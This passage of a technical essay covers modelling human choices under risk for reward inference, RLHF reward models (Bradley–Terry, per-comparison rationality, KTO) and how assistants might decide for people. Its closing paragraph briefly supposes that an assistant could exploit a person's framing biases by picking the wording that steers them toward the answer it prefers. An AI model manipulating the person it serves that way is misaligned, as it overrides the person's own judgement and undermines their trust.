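2. If they usually choose a worse option in some of these tests, use a risk-aware model. Estimate its parameters from the same people if possible, and otherwise use milder values than the 1992 medians.
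3. If no such test is possible, keep both models and let the data shift the weight between them.

In the log-loss example, an assistant that starts with even odds on the two models scores 0.41 with risk-neutral people and 0.63 with people who have the standard risk attitudes. Both scores are better than the 0.69 from ignoring the trip and close to the score of the correct model. The advantage of using both models is greater in the earlier example of ten trips, seven of them by the usual route, where each single-model assistant became almost certain of a different c. The assistant with both models puts the odds at 60 to 40 in favour of c being 50, which is reasonable when every trip carried the same risk.

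Whichever model a designer picks, the clearest sign that it is wrong is an inferred reward that changes with the odds. Suppose the noisy-rational assistant estimates the harm of a fall separately on days with different risks, using the saving that makes the person indifferent. For someone with c = 37 and the standard risk attitudes, it gets about 260 minutes when the risk is 1%, 190 when it is 5% and 125 when it is 30%. For a risk-neutral person, it would get the same figure at every risk level.

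A β that changes from one task to the next is another bad sign, as it was for the optimists. So is a β near zero when most people make the same choice, as in the cup-stacking study. The model may also be wrong if the assistant becomes more certain about the reward while its predictions of new choices don't improve, or if the errors in those predictions all go in the same direction.

A model can fit a person's choices well without revealing what they want. In the β study, the noisy-rational model fitted extremely short-sighted people well, with a stable β, but the observer still couldn't find their reward because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. A designer can check for this by listing the rewards that explain the data almost as well as the best one and seeing whether they lead to different actions.

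## Human feedback for language models

When developers train a language model on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard model of how people make these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for scoring items from paired comparisons.

### Bradley–Terry is a softmax over two options

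If the only options are answers A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), dividing the top and bottom of the noisy-rational formula by exp(β × r(A)) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If all comparisons are equally reliable, fixing β at 1 does not restrict the model, because the unit of reward is arbitrary.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical for large neural networks. Contractors compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The paper likens the learned rewards to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

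They also changed the softmax to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a rater has only a 0.7% chance of picking a clip that is worse by 5 units of reward, so a single slip can distort the learned rewards badly. The change raises that chance to 5.6%. But the better clip is still always the more likely choice, so if most raters prefer the worse of two answers, the reward model will learn that it is the better one.

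### Where prospect theory could matter

A rater comparing two finished texts can read both, so neither option has uncertain outcomes. Each text has probability 1, which the weighting curve leaves unchanged, so γ and δ have no effect.

The reference point and loss aversion can still matter. Suppose two answers have rewards of 4 and 6, the value function is straight on each side of the reference point, and β is 0.5. A rater who expected an answer worth 3 sees two gains that differ by 2, and picks the better answer 73% of the time. A rater who expected 7 sees two losses. With λ = 2.25, the difference in value between them is 4.5, and this rater picks the better answer 90% of the time. A reward model that ignores expectations would infer a much larger difference in quality from the second rater's choices, though it would still rank the answers correctly.

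Loss aversion can change the ranking if raters judge each quality of a text separately. An answer might be clearer than the rater expected, a gain of 3, but contain an unexpected error, a loss of 2. Its total is +1, so it should beat an answer that merely meets expectations. If the rater weights losses by λ = 2.25, the total becomes 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and the rater prefers the other answer. A rater who simply cares a lot about errors could make the same choice, so the reward model can't distinguish the two.

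Probability weighting matters when raters judge investment advice, a treatment plan or an AI agent's proposed action. Suppose a coding agent suggests a quick fix that saves 10 minutes in 99% of cases and wipes a database in the other 1%. At Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a rater is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the fix if restoring the database takes about 140 minutes. Fitting a noisy-rational reward model, with reward measured in minutes, to that indifference would give a loss of 0.99 × 10 / 0.01 = 990 minutes. Jeon and colleagues' formula for human feedback would produce the same error, because it uses the plain expected reward when an option has uncertain outcomes.

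A developer could instead show raters how the action turned out. That removes the uncertainty, but each label then depends on which outcome the rater happened to see, and 99 raters in 100 would see a fix that worked. The developer would have to learn a reward for each outcome and average the rewards, weighted by each outcome's actual probability.

### A separate β for each comparison

People's judgments of text can be biased even when no risk is involved. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

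Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of such judgments on a reward model. Earlier work, such as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted one β to each kind of feedback. Horter and colleagues give every comparison its own:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice. The symbol θ is a threshold for D, not the reward parameters, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. On the larger of their two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4:

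| Estimated probability of bias, D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

Training the reward model then minimises −ln logistic(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), summed over all comparisons. When two answers have equal rewards, a comparison with β = 0.05 produces a gradient on the reward difference that is a twentieth of the one produced with β = 1. At these settings, the method is close to discarding the flagged comparisons.

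The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy and the conjunction fallacy, as in the Linda problem. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases after Horter and colleagues removed those about stereotypes. They reduced each question to an unbiased answer and a biased one. They then simulated feedback, without human raters, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one. They also tried other ratios.

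They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, and counted how often Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Before any of this training, it gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time on CogBias.

| Biased to unbiased labels | Unbiased answers, β = 1 throughout | Unbiased answers, separate β |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
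| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the trained model almost always gave the biased answer when three in four labels were biased. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the answer with the higher reward, so even a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time.

On BRU, 49.2% of answers were unbiased with a separate β, compared with about 10% with a fixed β. The improvement over the untrained model was 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions.

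### Why a low β cannot reverse a bias

The results with a fixed β follow from the formula. If 75% of raters favour the biased answer, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

logistic(β × (r(biased) − r(unbiased))) = 0.75

r(biased) − r(unbiased) = ln 3 / β = 1.10 / β

The right-hand side is positive for any positive β, so the biased answer ranks first. Lowering β for everyone widens the gap, from 1.1 at β = 1 to 11 at β = 0.1. Horter and colleagues tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and all failed about equally badly.

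A separate β helps only if it is lower for the raters who chose the biased answer. When the two answers have equal estimated rewards, the three biased labels shift the estimate toward the biased answer in proportion to three times their β, and the one unbiased label shifts it toward the unbiased answer in proportion to its own β. The unbiased answer therefore gets the higher reward if the β for biased choices is less than a third of the β for unbiased ones. If biased labels outnumber unbiased ones five to one, it has to be less than a fifth.

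For example, in one of their experiments on BRU, they let β depend only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias, and not on which answer the rater chose. All raters of the same question then had the same β, and the trained model gave the unbiased answer just 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β.

The method also fails if every rater shares the bias. Flagging all their comparisons brings β close to zero, where either answer is about equally likely whatever the rewards are, so the comparisons reveal almost nothing. What little they do reveal still favours the biased answer. To treat a biased choice as evidence for the other answer, the behavioural model needs a term for the direction of the bias:

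P(biased answer) = logistic(β × (r(biased) − r(unbiased)) + b)

With b = 2, a 75% majority for the biased answer implies that β × (r(biased) − r(unbiased)) = 1.10 − 2 = −0.90, so the unbiased answer is better. With b = 1, the biased answer is still slightly better. The comparisons alone can't determine b, for the same reason that trips at a single level of risk could not separate the harm of a fall from loss aversion. A risk-aware model makes its correction using people's measured attitudes to risk, and a reward model would need similar measurements for other biases.

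Results depend heavily on how well the judge recognises biased answers. On BRU the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which recognised the biased answer in 98% of pairs. On CogBias it was a version of Mistral-7B, which was right 82% of the time after Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its consistent errors. Compared with a fixed β, results improved by over 80 points on each of the 21 biases that this judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it did little better than guess.

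The judge is so accurate that it is hard to tell how much the human labels contribute. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β. A more demanding comparison would train on the judge's verdicts and ignore the raters. If that worked as well, the method would amount to replacing people's preferences with a language model's. With real raters, there would often be no correct answer to check the judge against.

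### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The best-known use of prospect theory in training language models is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced as an alternative to *direct preference optimization* (DPO). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, DPO does without a separate reward model by putting an implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The implied reward of an answer is

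r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under a fixed reference copy)

DPO takes the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference copy from before training. This log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO multiplies it by a constant, also called β, which limits how far the model drifts from the reference copy and has nothing to do with how reliable raters are.

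KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, such as a thumbs-up from a user. It gives an answer the value

v = λ_D × logistic(β × (r − z)) if the label is "good"

v = λ_U × logistic(β × (z − r)) if the label is "bad"

and training maximises the average value. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model's answers in general have moved from the reference copy. The logistic curve flattens out for large gains and large losses, like prospect theory's value function, and is easier to optimise than a power function. The weights λ_D and λ_U take the place of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting on the grounds that people never see the full distribution of answers a model could give.

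In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that an AI system had rated, and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Training loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
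| KTO with a straight value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, "bad" labels count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, "good" labels count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Giving bad answers double weight, the setting closest to human loss aversion, lowered both scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, whereas people weigh losses more than gains. They suggest giving bad answers more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output.

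The weights in KTO's loss, λ_D and λ_U, were chosen because the trained models did well on benchmarks. An observer inferring a person's goal needs a λ that describes people, because a wrong value leads to a wrong reward. KTO's weights can describe no one and still be good settings if they produce a better model, so KTO's success is not evidence that raters follow prospect theory.

KTO is in fact closer to the noisy-rational model than its name suggests. Jeon and colleagues treat approval as a choice between what a robot did and what the person had expected, which gives

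P(approval) = logistic(β × (r(behaviour) − r(expected)))

With equal weights of 1, KTO's value for a good answer has exactly this form. KTO then maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas a standard fit maximises the average logarithm of that probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried the logarithm, which scored only 42.5% on GSM8K and 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. They argue that the version without the logarithm works better because it practically ignores answers whose implied reward strongly conflicts with their label, many of which may be mislabelled.

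Thumbs-up labels can carry information that comparisons lack. If a rater's reference point is 5, two answers worth 1 and 2 are both disappointing and two worth 11 and 12 are both welcome, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choice probabilities for both pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons do not determine how satisfied people are relative to a fixed reference point.

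"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also proves that, when raters contradict each other, KTO with equal weights makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. DPO can end up favouring the minority's answer if the reference model strongly preferred it. Following the majority works well against random errors, but it does not protect against a bias that most raters share.

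### Later work on prospect-theoretic losses

Later comparisons between KTO and DPO are much closer. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used training data from a model's own attempts at school mathematics problems. KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, beat the original by a statistically significant margin. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained both methods on the same candidate programs. KTO did slightly better on five of seven measures, and the two never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Both studies used tasks whose answers a program can check, so they show little about how the methods handle human judgments.

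*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. It argues that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. In practice, the method regularly updates the reference copy of the model during training and limits how much the probability of any single word fragment can count. With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of answers followed instructions as well as models that kept generating new answers during training. The latter had previously done 1.3 to 1.6 times better.

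Most of that gain came from updating the reference copy. The method also worked on automatically marked mathematics problems, where nobody's perception of probability is involved. More effective training therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as a better model of people. The researchers acknowledge that they took the weighting curve from experiments with money and that it may not apply to text.

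Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) have also adapted the idea to robots in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They use a similar loss to learn from labels that mark stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They set the two weights from the number of examples of each kind and a chosen level of importance, again without measuring anyone's loss aversion.

### Language models as models of people

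A developer could skip the formulas and ask a language model what a person would choose, or what a choice reveals about them. The language model then serves as the behavioural model, and its assumptions about people are harder to inspect than a value of β.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested such assumptions on the choices between gambles that Peterson and colleagues had collected. They asked five language models available by 2024 to predict what a participant would choose. The table shows how closely the models' predictions, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated with the option with the highest expected value and with people's actual choices. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

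| | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | 1 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the highest expected value. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

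The figure of 0.48 for people could reflect systematic risk attitudes, random error, or both, since a group of noisy-rational people would also score below 1. In any case, the predictions did not account for most of the variation in what people do.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which an observer sees someone choose between sets of sweets, or of electric shocks, and judges how much that person likes a particular item. For sweets, GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who reasoned almost exactly as if the person choosing were rational. People who check a language model's inferences may therefore find them convincing because they share its assumption that people choose rationally. None of the sets involved risk, so it is unclear how well the model or people would infer a goal from someone's choice of gamble.

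Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always maximises expected payoff. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default.

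These tests measured what the models would choose. A model could maximise expected payoff in its own choices and still predict correctly that people won't. No published study seems to have repeated the prediction task with newer models. *Position* (2026), which calls for more behavioural testing of AI systems, still cites the 2024 results as evidence that language models overestimate human rationality.

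If an assistant relied on a language model with that assumption, it would make the noisy-rational assistant's mistake on the icy shortcut and greatly overestimate how bad a fall is for the person. The developer can check for this by having the language model predict choices with known rewards and odds, then comparing its predictions with what people chose. If the model predicts poorly, the developer can train it on real choices, as Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did with the same dataset. The developer can also use the language model only to list a person's options and their possible outcomes, and calculate the choice probabilities with a risk-aware model fitted to people's choices.

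## Acting on the inference: predicting a person and serving them

A robot that works beside a person only has to predict what that person will do, while an assistant that makes choices on a person's behalf must also decide whether to choose as they would.

### Reaching for the right cup

Kwon and colleagues tested whether better predictions help a robot work with people by having ten members of the Stanford community stack cups with a real robot arm. As in the online study, a stable tower was worth 20 points, and an unstable one was worth 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. The robot had the positions of the five cups and instructions for stacking them, but it had to predict which cups the person would pick up. One version used the noisy-rational model for this, and the other used the risk-aware model. Participants practised five times with each version and learned from experience how often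 the towers fell. They then built one more tower with each version, and Kwon and colleagues evaluated those two attempts.

People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted they would build the unstable one, because that tower's average score is higher, so the robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan a new movement. The risk-aware robot predicted the stable tower and reached for a cup that helped build it. People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treat the distance as a measure of safety, since the arm travelled further when it got in someone's way.

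The result for time is fairly convincing for such a small study (p ≈ 0.02). The result for distance is weaker than Kwon and colleagues suggest. They report p < 0.05, but their t-statistic of 2.24 with 9 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.052 in an ordinary two-sided test. On the questionnaire, people rated the risk-aware robot more efficient and leaned towards preferring it (p < 0.07). They did not rate it significantly higher for enjoyment, understanding them or predicting their moves, though ten people are too few to rule out a real difference.

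The study shows that a correct prediction helps, whichever model it comes from. Expected utility with a square-root curve also predicts the stable tower, so a robot using that model could have made the same helpful movement.

Some of the noisy-rational robot's trouble may have come from acting on a prediction it had little reason to trust. When fitted to the online answers, that model gives the unstable tower a probability of only about 51%. Suppose that, compared with waiting to see which cup the person takes, a correct guess saves five seconds and a wrong one costs ten. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

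p × 5 > (1 − p) × 10, that is, if p > 2/3

A robot that is only 51% confident in its prediction should wait. A risk-aware robot that assigns the stable tower a probability of 84% should act on its guess, which saves 2.6 seconds on average. With this kind of planning, the worse model would make the task take slightly longer but wouldn't lead the robot and the person to compete for cups.

The stakes are far more lopsided for the self-driving car waiting to turn left. If waiting loses 20 seconds and a near-collision is as bad as losing 2,000 seconds, the car should wait whenever the oncoming driver has more than a 1% chance of running the light. Both models will often put the chance above 1%, and then the choice of model doesn't matter. But a noisy-rational model with a high β is dangerous because it may put the chance close to zero, and the car would then turn.

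### A partner whose attitude to risk is unknown

People treat risk differently, and a robot may have to work with someone it has never met. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, describe an agent for this situation, which reasons about its partner's attitude to risk and adapts to it. (A *theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.)

The same researchers explain a closely related method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited in 2025. It starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is in each situation. After an action, it compares Q with a target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. When chance decides what happens next, there are several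 possible targets, each with its own probability. A standard agent would average them. Smith and Zhang put them through cumulative prospect theory:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (prospect value of the targets − old Q)

Suppose an action yields 10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%. Its average payoff is 7. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero, its prospect value is only about 0.05, so a partner with those parameters would hardly care whether they took it or got nothing.

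The value of the next situation already includes the same distortions, so in a long task the method applies them again at every step. A person who weighs a whole plan once might behave quite differently.

Both partners reason a limited number of steps about what the other will do, then choose by a softmax. Smith and Zhang repeat the training for many settings of the prospect-theory parameters, which gives the robot a range of possible partners without any human data. An observer with such a range can use Bayes' rule to identify a partner. For example, if bold partners take a risky route 70% of the time and cautious ones 20%, one risky move raises the probability that a partner is bold from 50% to 78%, and three in a row raise it to 98%.

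Smith and Zhang tested an agent that modelled its partner's choices with prospect theory. In simulations with risk-sensitive partners, its teams performed better than those of an agent that modelled its partner as rational, and their behaviour fitted the partner's attitude to risk more closely. But the simulated partners also followed prospect theory, so the gain might be much smaller with real people, whose choices may not fit the theory.

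The workshop paper looks at the opposite case, in which the robot is wrong about its partner. Smith and Zhang trained one robot to work with cautious people and another to work with bold ones. They then paired each robot with the right or the wrong kind of person for a series of seven risky pursuit games. They tried to make some people cautious by warning them of a high chance of a large penalty, and others bold by mentioning a low chance of a small one. Their analysis used 38 people and excluded eight who did not respond to this as intended.

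With the wrong robot, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer to finish their games. People rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. The teams' behaviour also moved away from what the person wanted, with more risk-taking when the person was cautious and less when the person was bold.

These results don't establish that prospect theory describes the participants. Smith and Zhang changed what people believed about the penalty, and a noisy-rational person with those beliefs would also become more cautious or bolder. The design also didn't include a robot that assumed a risk-neutral partner, so we can't tell whether a wrong risk-aware model is worse than a noisy-rational one. Still, a robot that commits early to one type of partner seems unwise. Smith and Zhang plan to make the robot allow for its own uncertainty and explain itself when it has misjudged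 someone.

### One choice under four policies

Kwon and colleagues encouraged their participants to earn as many points as possible, and the tower that most people built averages one point less than the other. By that standard, the risk-aware robot helped them build the worse tower faster. That hardly matters when the person is doing the choosing. But suppose an assistant has to choose for someone between 20 sure points and a 20% chance of 105. It has four options:

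- copy the person's attitude to risk
- remove it and maximise expected reward
- keep some parts of it and correct others
- ask the person

The table applies the first three to someone with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. "Counting from 20" means the person treats the sure 20 points as already theirs, so they see the gamble as an 80% chance of losing 20 and a 20% chance of gaining 85.

| Policy | Value of 20 sure points | Value of the gamble | Choice |
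|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything, counting from 0 | 14.0 | 15.7 | Gamble |
| Copy everything, counting from 20 | 0 | −8.0 | 20 points |
| Remove everything | 20 | 21 | Gamble |
| Keep only the curved value function, counting from 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 20 points |
| Keep only loss aversion, counting from 20 | 0 | −19 | 20 points |
| Keep only probability weighting, counting from 0 | 20 | 27.4 | Gamble |

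Copying the person's choice gives two different answers because that choice depends on where they start counting. Correcting their risk attitude can also make the assistant more cautious rather than bolder. When counting from 0, the person gambles because they treat a 20% chance as 26%. If the assistant corrects that probability but keeps the curved value function, it chooses the sure points.

An assistant that copies a person's choices doesn't have to judge which of them are mistakes, but it also repeats choices that few people would defend. The person in the earlier examples would pay $8 for a lottery ticket worth $5 on average, and $7 to insure against an average loss of $5. An assistant that made both trades every week would lose them about $260 a year. Some people enjoy having a lottery ticket or sleep better with insurance, but only if they know they have it.

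Removing the risk attitude gives the highest average reward, provided the assistant has the right reward, including how much the person minds a collapse. The average also says little about a single round, in which the gamble pays nothing 80% of the time. Its advantage becomes dependable only over a very long series:

| Rounds, same option every time | Average lead of the gamble | Chance that the gamble earns more in total |
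|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 20% |
| 100 | 100 points | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 points | 77% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 points | 99% |

A cautious person may therefore prefer different options in a short series of rounds than in a long one. Someone whose utility is the square root of their total points should take the sure option if there are ten rounds and the gamble if there are a hundred. An assistant that copied their caution one round at a time would keep taking the sure points even in the hundred-round series. Before copying a person's risk attitude, the assistant needs to know whether it applies to each round or to the total.

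### Is a risk attitude a mistake?

Under the third policy, someone has to decide which parts of a risk attitude are errors. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, developed the correction for health surveys described earlier because two standard methods that should agree gave different results. In the standard gamble, people name a chance. In the other method, the interviewer names the chance and people name the sure outcome that would be just as good as the gamble.

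The towers can show how the methods give different answers. Suppose someone with the standard parameters is asked what chance of 105 points would be as good as a sure 20 points. The question makes them think of the 20 points as theirs, so they ask for a chance of about 35%. The interviewer then offers a 35% chance of 105 points and asks what sure amount would be as good. Now they count from zero and say 31, although their first answer valued the same gamble at 20.

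Correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting removed the discrepancy in Bleichrodt and colleagues' own experiment. *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* tested five adjustments to the first method, but only one, a version of prospect theory that includes loss aversion, made the answers more consistent.

As Sugden points out, Bleichrodt and colleagues blame the inconsistencies on the measuring instruments rather than on anyone's irrationality. When there is time, they would rather have an interviewer ask the person to reconsider conflicting answers, and they offer the formula as a "quick and dirty" substitute. An AI assistant can easily hold that conversation, so it has less excuse for relying on the substitute.

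Sugden's main objection is that expected utility cannot identify anyone's true preferences. It requires preferences to be consistent, but many different sets of preferences are. Someone who values every point equally should gamble on the unstable tower, and someone with a square-root utility should take the sure 20. Both sets of preferences are consistent, so the theory gives no reason to call either choice a mistake.

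Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, take the criticism further, arguing that economists who try to strip out people's errors picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell has a psychology, including loss aversion, but nobody explains how the agent inside thinks or where its preferences come from. They illustrate the difficulty with a well-known experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but $3.12 could be too low just as easily as $7.12 could be too high.

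They accept that some choices really are mistakes. For example, when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less, so we can rank the options by price without any theory of how customers think. There is no such ranking for the mug, or for the two towers once a person's feelings about risk count.

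One reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality. Only the procedural kind seems to need an inner agent. Structural rationality can serve as an outside standard for a person's preferences, even if no part of the person reasons that way. This answers the psychological objection, but the assistant still has to find out which consistent set of preferences is the person's.

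Another reply is that people sometimes decide for themselves which valuation to accept. If a mug owner sees both prices and says, "I only wanted $7 because it was already mine", their own judgment supports the lower valuation. Someone else might stand by the higher price, or have no view. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, also takes Sugden's critique seriously and responds by rethinking the basis for a non-paternalist measure of welfare.

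### Caution without error

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends some risk aversion from a different direction. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person can be more cautious than expected utility permits. Her theory adds a *risk function* r, which determines how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

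u(worse) + r(chance of the better outcome) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each point is worth the same, the unstable tower has a value of 0.2² × 105 = 4.2, far below the sure 20. Much milder caution would lead to the same choice, since r(0.2) only has to be below 0.19.

Buchak argues that wanting things and knowing the odds don't settle how to pursue what you want. One person may care more about avoiding the worst result, another about keeping a chance of the best, and neither has misunderstood anything. The formula looks similar to probability weighting, but the person in her account knows that the chance is 20%. Her account also has no reference point, so describing the 20 points as already theirs changes nothing. An assistant that followed Buchak would preserve a person's consistent caution, but it would correct choices that depended on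 a misjudged chance or on the wording.

A person with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 4.2 sure points, the same as someone with a square-root utility. The assistant therefore can't tell from the choice between the towers whether the person's caution comes from the risk function or from how they value the points, but it doesn't need to know that for this decision.

The usual objection to theories like Buchak's involves choices made in stages. In the Allais pattern, people answer two questions about a draw from a hundred tickets. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with one losing ticket, but prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. Suppose they first learn whether their ticket is one of the 34 on which the options differ. If it is, both questions leave them with the same choice, between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Either choice then contradicts what they would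 have chosen beforehand in one of the two questions.

A defender can answer that people should make a plan at the start and stick to it. This is difficult for someone who has just learned they can have $2,400, but easy for software. The assistant would have to find out whether the person wants it to carry out the original plan or reconsider at every stage. Someone who wants it to reconsider may end up with choices they would have rejected at the start.

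### Mistakes about the facts

False beliefs are easier to deal with than risk attitudes. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate people whose memories decay but who choose sensibly given what they remember. In their task, a person looks at an object in one room, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching goal. Someone who has forgotten the object may turn the wrong way, and an observer who assumed a perfect memory would think they wanted the other goal.

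The assistant works out how quickly the person forgets, usually from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour, and uses this to decide how to help. It gives a reminder if the person's memory is only a little unreliable, and tells them which way to go if it is very poor. Neither changes the person's goal. The method relies on knowing the task and the general way memory fails, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

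The same approach works for the towers. Some participants in the online study may have thought the chance of success was lower than one in five. An assistant can tell them the correct figure and see whether they change their minds. If they do, they had the odds wrong, and no one has to argue about what rationality requires. If they still want the sure points, something else explains their caution, and the assistant has more reason to respect it.

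### When to ask

An assistant can handle most decisions without resolving the philosophical dispute. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Use the model that predicts the person best to anticipate what they will do, whatever one thinks of their reasons.
2. Before choosing for them, write down which parts of their risk attitude the system treats as errors. Misreading a stated probability is a reasonable candidate. Loss aversion is more doubtful, and a steady dislike of bad outcomes more doubtful still.
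3. Work out the decision again with each disputed part kept and removed, and with other plausible rewards.
4. If the decision stays the same, go ahead. If it changes and enough is at stake, ask.

The second step lets the person or a regulator see the judgement and object to it, though it does not make the judgement correct. Sugden defends public officials' use of Bleichrodt and colleagues' method partly because it makes the officials' own standards explicit.

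The third step often shows that the assistant should ask about the stakes rather than the person's risk attitude. On the frosty day in the route example, the person with c = 37 would go direct whether or not the assistant copied their risk attitude. The decision did depend on whether c was 37 or 190, so the assistant should ask how bad a fall would be.

For the towers, the better choice depends on the person's utility, and one mistake is much larger than the other. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the person values every point equally or has a square-root utility. If they value points equally, taking the sure 20 loses them one point on average. If they have a square-root utility, the gamble is worth only 4.2 sure points to them, so taking it loses them the equivalent of 15.8. Without asking, the assistant should take the sure points unless it is at least 94% certain that the person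 values points equally (15.8 / 16.8). At even odds, taking the sure points loses only half a point on average, so for a single round the question is probably not worth the interruption. Over a hundred rounds with the same option each time, both kinds of person should prefer the gamble, so the assistant doesn't need to ask then either.

When a question is worth asking, its wording can change the answer. At Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and β = 0.1, someone who counts from zero takes the gamble 54% of the time, while someone who thinks of the 20 points as theirs takes it 31% of the time. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, suggest that drivers may accept different risks when the aim is "gaining time" than when it is "avoiding being late". They study people and AI systems as opponents in games, where a machine might exploit such biases. An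 assistant with a good risk-aware model could exploit them in the person it serves, by choosing the wording that leads to the answer it expects or prefers.

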